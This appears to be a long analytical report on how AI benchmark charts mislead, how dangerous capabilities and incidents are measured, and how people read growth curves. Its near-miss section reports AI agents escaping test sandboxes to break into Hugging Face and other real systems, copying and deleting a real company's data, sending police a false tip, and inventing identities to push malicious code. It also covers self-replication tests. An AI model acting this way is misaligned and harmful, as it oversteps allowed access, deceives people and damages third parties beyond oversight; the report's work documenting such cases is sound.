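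Voting helps a lot when a model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one wrong answer 20% of the time, and scatters its other attempts across different answers. It will probably fail on a single try, but over 64 tries the correct answer gets more votes than the common wrong one about 98% of the time. The method is legitimate, but it uses 64 times as much computing, and a fair comparison has to use it for every model.

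Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, defended the company and replied that OpenAI had also published misleading charts. TechEdt (2025) notes that OpenAI's earlier comparisons were mainly between its own models. An independent researcher then redrew the chart with nearly every model's score at 64 tries, which was more useful than either company's argument. The disputed difference was small in any case. The exam has 15 questions, so a lead of 6.7 points is one question, or two if the score covers both of that year's exams.

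xAI's charts for Grok 4, in July 2025, had a related problem. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objected that xAI had reported scores with a programming tool on two competitions that people take by hand, and had marked a third competition itself without much transparency. The analysis called some of the charts misleading but said that these faults didn't undermine its overall conclusions about the model.

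### A special model on a public leaderboard

LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. It converts the votes into ratings like those in chess. A model rated *d* points above another is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time and a 10-point lead means 51%.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models. *Llama 4*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces the announcement, in which Meta credited "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model with a rating of 1417. Meta released a different version to the public. *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that researchers found Meta's fine print, which described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality".

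LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this Llama 4 model was customised. It tightened its policies and published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the customised version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in these contests. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

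Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions. It had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and the benchmark site's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta also denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

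*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued later that month that the site's own practices were part of the problem. A few companies could test many private variants and publish only the best result, and the paper identified 27 variants that Meta had tested before the Llama 4 release. Because every rating contains some error, the highest of many ratings tends to be too high. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

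The researchers also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely available weights had together received 29.7%. Companies can train on this data. In the researchers' experiments, access to it improved a model's performance on questions like the site's by up to 112% in relative terms. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

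LMArena disputed some of the figures. It replied that companies submitting more variants aren't getting special treatment, because any company may submit as many as it likes. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public can't use. This reasonably answers the charge of favouritism but not the statistical objection. Fresh votes after release would gradually remove the benefit of luck, but not the benefit of having tuned a model to please the site's visitors, and a buyer may not want a model tuned that way.

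### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A table in the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". Sol's score came from ARC Prize's standard harness.

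ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, so a model that loses its earlier reasoning is at a serious disadvantage. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting off the oldest part. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with both harnesses and the cost of each run.

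| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

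Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off and OpenAI's memory features on than it did at maximum effort on the standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less.

Both scores are genuine. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI can fairly argue that customers will use those features, but it was misleading to compare a 99.9% score from the adapter with a 7.8% score from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score still rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

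OpenAI had good reason to know that the comparison was unequal. Five weeks earlier, its own *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that the same two settings raised Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. A proportional improvement on the private puzzles would have taken Sol from 7.8% to about 22%. Claude Opus 5 might have gained even more, since a harness built by Nvidia enabled it to clear every level.

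Many outlets repeated the unequal comparison, including The Next Web, as its *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits. Some later criticism overcorrected. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* called OpenAI's harness proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, but according to The Next Web, it uses documented features that any developer building on OpenAI's models can switch on. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that, because its puzzles are closed and predictable in a way that the real world isn't.

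### Numbers that moved after publication

Some of Astra's other scores changed within hours. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and asked OpenAI to explain the differences. The last column below gives the figures from a later copy.

| Score | First copy, 3 September | About three hours later | 4 September | Later copy |
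|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks on recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review | 5.5% |

All five scores ended where they had started. For a while the edits made Astra's lead in mathematics look bigger than it was, though the drop in Fable 5.1's score was only about four problems. The change to Sol's cybersecurity score made Astra look worse by comparison, and two Anthropic scores on a health test went up, so the edits don't look like a consistent effort to flatter one model. OpenAI said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points from run to run and that it had made fixes so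 that the numbers were its best estimates.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, were more suspicious. They told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun its tests under different conditions and publish the best results, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". OpenAI discloses in its post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", and this seems to have raised its ARC-AGI-3 score. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. The 1.3-point gain probably came only from picking the best of six runs.

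In June 2026 Anthropic corrected a launch chart that had made its own model look worse. The original chart plotted Claude Sonnet 5's performance against cost on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, and showed it trailing the more expensive Opus 4.8. According to a dated note in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), the original data came from a simpler method than Anthropic normally uses. The replacement chart showed the two models roughly level. In *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, the developer Vincent Schmalbach noted that the cost axis had also grown from about $10 to $50, which gave the curve room to rise. He accepted that the new method might be better, but he wanted Anthropic to publish both charts with their data so that readers could judge.

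### Faults that are easy and hard to catch

| Fault | Example | What a reader needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing error | GPT-5's bars | The labels on the chart |
| Cut axis | Scores of 80% and 84%, drawn from 78% | The numbers on the axis |
| Unequal test conditions | Grok 3's 64 tries, Astra's harness | The method behind every score |
| Chosen comparisons | Llama 4's special version | The results that the company left out |
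| Training on the test | Leaked SWE-bench problems | The training data, or a new private test |

The GPT-5 slides were the easiest to mock but probably did the least damage, because everyone could see the contradiction. The faults lower in the table are harder to spot because the chart still looks normal.

Selective comparisons are common in launch charts and often only mildly misleading. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 included graphs of score against cost. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz says the comparisons were, as always, "somewhat selected", and describes one graph as comical because it showed a rival model on its most expensive setting for no good reason. Other graphs included only OpenAI models. Some companies also publish unfavourable results. Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *The table was honest* checked xAI's table for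 Grok 4.6 in August 2026 and found rival models ahead on seven of the ten tests. OpenAI's table for Astra also contained unfavourable results. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and behind Fable 5.1's 65.7.

Training on the test is the hardest fault to prove. A model's training data can include leaked questions, or its developers can train it so heavily on similar ones that its score is a poor guide to how well it does other work. After Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, Google employees reportedly doubted that its excellent test results reflected its ability to write real software. Edwin Chen, who founded the data company Surge AI, compared the model to a student who aces the entrance exam and then struggles at work. Google DeepMind rejected the criticism. Focus.ua's *Gemini 4 Argon разочарует на практике* relays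 this account from a Bloomberg report with anonymous sources, and was published before the public could use the model.

### Whether the charts cost companies trust

Critics often say that misleading charts erode trust. FlowingData thought a botched chart looked bad for a tool that demands a lot of trust, and Schmalbach wrote that developers' goodwill disappears in "tiny moments" like the Sonnet 5 edit. Neither measured the effect on trust, but specialists did notice the errors, journalists reported them widely, and OpenAI apologised.

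Surveys show that many people distrust AI companies, but they don't show that charts are the reason. The Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey run by a public relations firm, found that trust in AI companies fell from 61% to 53% worldwide between 2019 and 2024, and from 50% to 35% in the United States. All the launches described here came after that decline. The survey question also measures trust in general, which can depend on concerns such as privacy and jobs, so it doesn't separately measure whether people believe the companies' performance claims.

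Researchers could test the claim directly by showing one group a distorted launch chart, revealing the distortion, and then measuring whether that group believes the next company's accurate chart less than a group that saw only accurate ones. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI charts. The studies of cut axes tested whether people misjudge a graph, not whether they trust later graphs less. A chart might mislead people without reducing their trust, because they never find out.

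Some loss of trust would be healthy, since launch charts are advertising. But readers might also discount accurate charts, which would make capability charts less useful as warnings. Someone who dismisses Astra's 99.9% as hype could easily miss the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, which ARC Prize measured under the same conditions for both models. This is a plausible guess about how readers would react.

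### Re-runs, stated conditions and error bars

Independent testers have corrected several launch claims. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's tests the following spring, OpenAI's newer o4-mini scored highest, at between 15% and 19%, and the released o3 came third. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* gives two innocent reasons for the difference: OpenAI had tested a prerelease version, and the set of problems had since changed. According to *Nobody's Perfect*, ARC Prize confirmed the first reason, saying that every released version of o3 was smaller than the one it had tested.

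Outside benchmarks may not be fully independent either. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and apparently told Epoch to keep this quiet until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. The funding came to light after a contractor complained on LessWrong that mathematicians who had written problems for the test didn't know about it. OpenAI's funding doesn't make the scores wrong, but readers needed to know about it when they saw o3's 25% score.

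ARC Prize has gone furthest in stating test conditions. It now reports results from both harnesses, labels each one, and gives the cost of every run. Artificial Analysis also runs its own tests, and rebuilt its index in September with more private questions to make gaming harder. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that it is normal for scores to shift in the last days before a launch, and that companies should routinely explain what changed when they revise a figure. Anthropic's dated note on Sonnet 5 partly meets that standard, although Schmalbach's request for both sets of data goes further.

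Most launch charts, including OpenAI's table for Astra, still lack error bars, which matter most on small tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, so a score of 87.8% has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way. Chance could therefore easily produce Fable 5.1's 4.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 14.6-point lead over Sol is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is much more likely to be real.

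## Indicators of danger and harm to set beside the capability curves

Even a launch chart with fair comparisons and error bars would not show whether the model makes anyone less safe. Indicators meant to measure this include tests of dangerous skills, which work much like ordinary benchmarks, as well as counts of accidents and records of damage. Indicators closer to actual damage should matter more to the public, but their data arrive later and depend more on who chooses to report.

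### Tests of dangerous abilities

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to study the abilities and risks of frontier models, which it often tests before release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time-horizon method to cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at AISI's success rate of 80%, which is stricter than the 50% in METR's best-known chart.

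In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then far above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

AISI gives each model a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. The cap keeps results comparable over the years but understates what the models can do. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The newest models are at the edge of what the suite can measure, as they are on METR's chart. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks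 and used experts' estimates for the rest. The February doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, so the trend up to that point looks fairly secure.

AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks for models to attack. In one, The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold inside a small, weakly defended network and needs 32 steps to take it over. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95% intervals are 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5, so chance could easily explain the difference.

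The next step up was much larger. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of tokens, and that AISI had planned to use the range for several months. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* says that Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Such a large change within a few months is alarming, but it also means that the range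 is already saturated.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and no human defenders on the network. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. This is compatible with AISI's statement, which was about the models' skill rather than their chances against real targets. Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and the public version has stricter safeguards.

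AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 tasks that test self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI ran the tests in a closed environment, using simulated versions of outside services where possible. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. To replicate, a model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. With an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI takes failure at some of the necessary steps to mean that a model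 probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that passes every step might still fail at the whole process. At the time of the trends report, AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted.

### Measuring help given to people

The usual fear about biological weapons is that a model will help a person with little training. AISI's trends report gives two relevant results, both from written tasks. The best models score almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about laboratory problems. Non-experts with access to a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet.

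Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the advantage carries over to a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading models of the time, with safety filters off. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group each person was in.

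Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

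The trial was too small to settle the question because the tasks turned out much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make novices several times as likely to succeed.

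Such a trial measures something closer to the danger than a test score does, but it takes much longer. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released several stronger models. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of what frontier AI can do. AISI has said that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but its trends report gives no success rates for a comparison group.

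### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022. Human editors review each submission, so the records are fairly reliable, but the database grows slowly and over-represents well-publicised cases and English-language news.

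The OECD's monitor uses software to find AI incidents in news reports in many languages. It logged a record 435 in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month. At that average rate, it would log about 3,900 incidents a year, eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. Most of that gap must come from how the two collect cases, since they cover the same world. Stanford HAI charts both but relies mainly on the AI Incident Database because its records are more stable.

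In OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the automatic method logged a news story about more than 300 incidents as one entry. The story's figures came from the Loss of Control Observatory, an AISI-funded project that collects cases of AI systems deceiving users or ignoring their instructions. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents so far that year and thinks the true number is higher, because it relies on people posting about their experiences on X. Most of those people are software developers, so the count probably rises whenever more developers start using AI agents.

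According to the summary on the OECD's site, July's total was nearly double June's. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives a longer comparison from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which runs the observatory. The Centre counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, against a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The same surge is therefore almost a doubling if the chart starts in June, but an 8% increase if it starts in March.

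A count also gives every incident the same weight. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok, romance scams with fake videos of a Chinese actor, and copies of a bankrupt fabric retailer's website that stole shoppers' card details. In November 2026 an AI-assisted attack on the UK's benefits department left millions of claimants without many of its online services into a fifth day, according to TRT Haber. Each would count as one incident. Multiplying the number of people affected by the days they went without the service would describe the benefits attack much better. Someone would still have to work out how much the attackers had depended on AI, and the government had not yet said who they were.

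### From a count to a rate

The number of reported incidents is the number of AI users, times the number of harmful events per user, times the share of those events that reaches the database. A rise in any one of the three can raise it. The example below uses the real incident counts for 2024 and 2025 but invented figures for users and for the share of events reported.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
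|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 233 | 362 | +55% |
| People using AI (invented) | 1 billion | 1.4 billion | +40% |
| Reported incidents per billion users | 233 | 259 | +11% |
| Share of events reported (invented) | 10% | 12% | |
| Estimated events, reported or not | 2,330 | 3,020 | +29% |
| Estimated events per billion users | 2,330 | 2,155 | −8% |

Under these assumptions, total harm from AI rose 29% in 2025, while harm per user fell slightly. People planning help for victims need the total, and people judging whether developers are making their products safer need the rate per user. The 55% rise in the count would mislead both groups.

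Figures for AI use exist, but they don't match the incident databases well. ComplexDiscovery, a trade news site, reports the AI Index's findings that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years and that 88% of organisations use AI. The incident databases also cover older systems, such as facial recognition, and many victims of AI never used it, such as a woman who sends money to scammers using AI to pose as an actor.

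Surveys don't rely on journalists to report incidents. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, though this is a small group. The flat 8% suggests that much of the increase in the incident databases came from more reporting or from harm outside companies, such as scams. Companies may also fail to notice incidents or prefer not to admit them.

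### Near misses during tests

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and suspected an autonomous agent, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI said that nobody had intended the attack and that it resulted from the agents trying to do well on the test. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

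More disclosures followed from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists them by announcement date, which was often months after the event.

| Event | Date of event | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test | May | 18 September | about 4 months |
| AI agents tried and failed to hack a Canadian government site | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | about 4 months |
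| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 14 weeks |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October | 12 weeks |

All five cases happened before the end of July, but a chart by announcement date would show incidents increasing through September and October. The same delays mean that incidents from the autumn may not be public yet, so it isn't safe to conclude that incidents stopped after July.

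Outsiders revealed several of the cases. Google confirmed its incidents after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, and Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found the Canadian attempts but couldn't confidently attribute them to any company. Australia's prime minister announced the breach of the health portal and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. The number of known near misses depends partly on how many people are looking for them.

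Some of these cases were harmless. The Australian portal held only aggregate statistics, and the police marked the tip as spam. Others did real but limited damage. Hindustan Times reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company whose name resembled that of the test's invented target, copied the company's user data and erased some records. The harm was small, but the case is also a near miss because a similar mistake could hit a hospital.

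Industry critics attribute many of the incidents to lax security at the companies, not to anything new about the agents. The evidence partly supports them. The testing firm Irregular ran the tests behind both the Google and Meta cases, and its spokesperson said that Meta's involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed, so the announcements are not independent signs of danger. But a security flaw matters only if the agent can exploit it and use the access it gains, and a weaker model in the same faulty environment would probably have done nothing. If companies stayed equally careless, near misses would still become more common as models improved.

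In October, Anthropic described an incident that is harder to attribute to carelessness. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network, and the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even by telling it that it was dealing with real people. The company says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

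Companies can calculate near-miss rates more easily than journalists can, because they keep records of their tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. With so few incidents, the 95% interval is wide, from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. The rate would be much higher if it covered only the runs in which the model could accidentally reach the internet. Even so, if every company published its numbers of runs and incidents, readers could follow a trend that doesn't depend on press coverage.

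The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a scale for grading how serious such cases are. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones for what "motivated" the model and how training produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would do the investigating or at least review it, according to The Decoder. A plain count of incidents gives a false tip the same weight as a break-in. Both proposals would help with this, but they depend on companies handing over the details.

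### Reporting rules, thresholds, scorecards and clocks

The EU and California already require some reporting. The EU's AI Act requires the developers it covers to report serious incidents, such as those that cause deaths, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. California's law requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary every year. These summaries could give the public a count of incidents that uses one definition and doesn't rely on news coverage.

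The main objection is that the definitions leave out most of what happened in 2026. Under the Californian law, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either from the cases in the table. The law also covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A broader definition would catch more near misses, but it would make more careful companies seem more dangerous, because a company that searches 141,000 test runs will find more incidents than one that doesn't look.

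OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and commits the company to stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. A public display could show which models have crossed which thresholds, using only the companies' test results and their judgements about them. However, each company sets its own thresholds, decides when a model has crossed them, and can change its policy. When OpenAI revised its policy in 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

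*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a September 2026 declaration by the leaders of Finland and Norway, asks governments to set limits on AI systems through international standards, compulsory tests before release, and a legal ban on selling systems that fail. This would require tests that governments agree on and that stay useful for years, but Zero Energy, a test that took five months to build, was beaten in less than a day.

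Scorecards grade companies instead of models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading companies for its AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford HAI reports, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025.

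Scorecards are easy to produce because they rely mostly on public documents and companies' answers to questions, but for the same reason they measure policies and openness more than safety. Anthropic, the best-graded company of 2025, disclosed four cybersecurity incidents in 2026. A transparency index should reward that disclosure, so a company's score could rise because of events that made people trust it less. An index's average can also change because new companies are added or its questions change.

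Symbolic clocks need the least data. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has run its Doomsday Clock since 1947, at first for nuclear war and now for several threats including AI. IMD, a Swiss business school, started an AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight and by September 2025 had moved it to 20 minutes. IMD sets the clock by its researchers' judgement of how capable and independent AI has become and how well governments regulate it.

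Anyone can understand a clock, but the objection is that a minute on it doesn't stand for anything, so nobody can check whether 20 minutes was right or whether the danger had grown by nine minutes. Like a benchmark, a clock also runs short of space near the top of its scale, and since 2020 the *Bulletin* has had to count the distance to midnight in seconds.

### Capability and safeguards on one chart

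Some displays put a measure of capability beside a measure of protection, so that readers can see whether protection is keeping up with capability. The 1985 ozone paper similarly paired its measurements with CFC levels. AISI's trends report has one of the few examples for AI, comparing each model's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with how well the model resisted attempts to make it break its rules. The two were almost unrelated (*R*² = 0.097), with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work its developer puts into them.

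There is little data for more displays like this. Stanford HAI compared which test results seven leading developers publish for their models. Nearly all report results on the common capability benchmarks, but most results on shared tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness are missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these tests. Developers run safety tests internally, but outsiders can't put the results on one chart because the companies don't use the same tests.

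A chart over time can also mislead by its choice of units. AISI timed how long its experts needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The older one took 10 minutes and the newer one more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber time horizon grows only 2.4-fold in six months. Hours of expert effort and hours of task length aren't comparable, but a chart with both lines would seem to show safeguards improving much faster than danger grows. The person drawing it could also scale the two axes to make either line look steeper. The 40-fold figure covers only two models and biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. AISI got past the safeguards of both models, as it has with every system it has tested.

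AISI says that models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed models by four to eight months. Safeguards on these open models are easy to remove, so the lag is a rough measure of what AISI calls the "adaptation buffer", the time defenders have between learning of a dangerous ability and facing criminals who can use it. At AISI's February rate, the best models' cyber horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3 during the lag. A chart of open and closed models as two curves in the same unit would show the buffer as the horizontal distance between them, and people could see it widen or shrink.

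Plotting harm beside capability is the most obvious pairing, but for the gravest risks it is also the hardest, because a catastrophe would show up on the harm line only once it had happened. The UK government makes a similar case for AISI's work, saying it wants to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, ten years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above 26%. If the risk is rising, as those who warn about AI believe, the record is even weaker evidence.

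This is a good reason not to wait for the harm line, but a poor reason to leave it out. Fraud and cyberattacks already happen often enough for a count of damage to be useful. Measures of damage can also show whether tests of dangerous abilities measure what people think they measure. If scores on AISI's ranges keep climbing while successful AI-assisted break-ins stay rare, either defences are working or the ranges are a bad guide to real attacks. Somebody would have to find out which, as Hong and colleagues tried to do for biology.

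## What tests and polls show about public reactions

A chart can warn people only if they read it roughly correctly and think it matters. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people read rising curves, first with abstract series of numbers and later with epidemics. Campaigners and pollsters have tested which dangers of AI worry people. The two kinds of research hardly overlap, because the psychologists didn't use AI charts and the campaigners mostly tested arguments in words.

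### Underestimating growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue an exponentially growing series by intuition. Nine in ten guessed less than half of the formula's value for the tenth year. A follow-up paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes their model of the mistake. If each step multiplies the series by *e*^*b*, people continue it as though each step multiplied it by *α* × *e*^(*βb*), where *α* is about 1 and *β* is usually below 0.2. For a series that doubles at every step, a *β* of 0.2 means people expect growth of about 15% per step. After ten steps they expect the series to have quadrupled, but it has grown 1,024-fold. Giving people more data points did not improve their guesses.

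The researchers hadn't told participants which rule produced the numbers, so a slower continuation was not strictly wrong. Studies of real epidemics avoid this problem because guesses can be checked against the true counts. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three studies with American online workers in the second half of March 2020. In one, participants guessed the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

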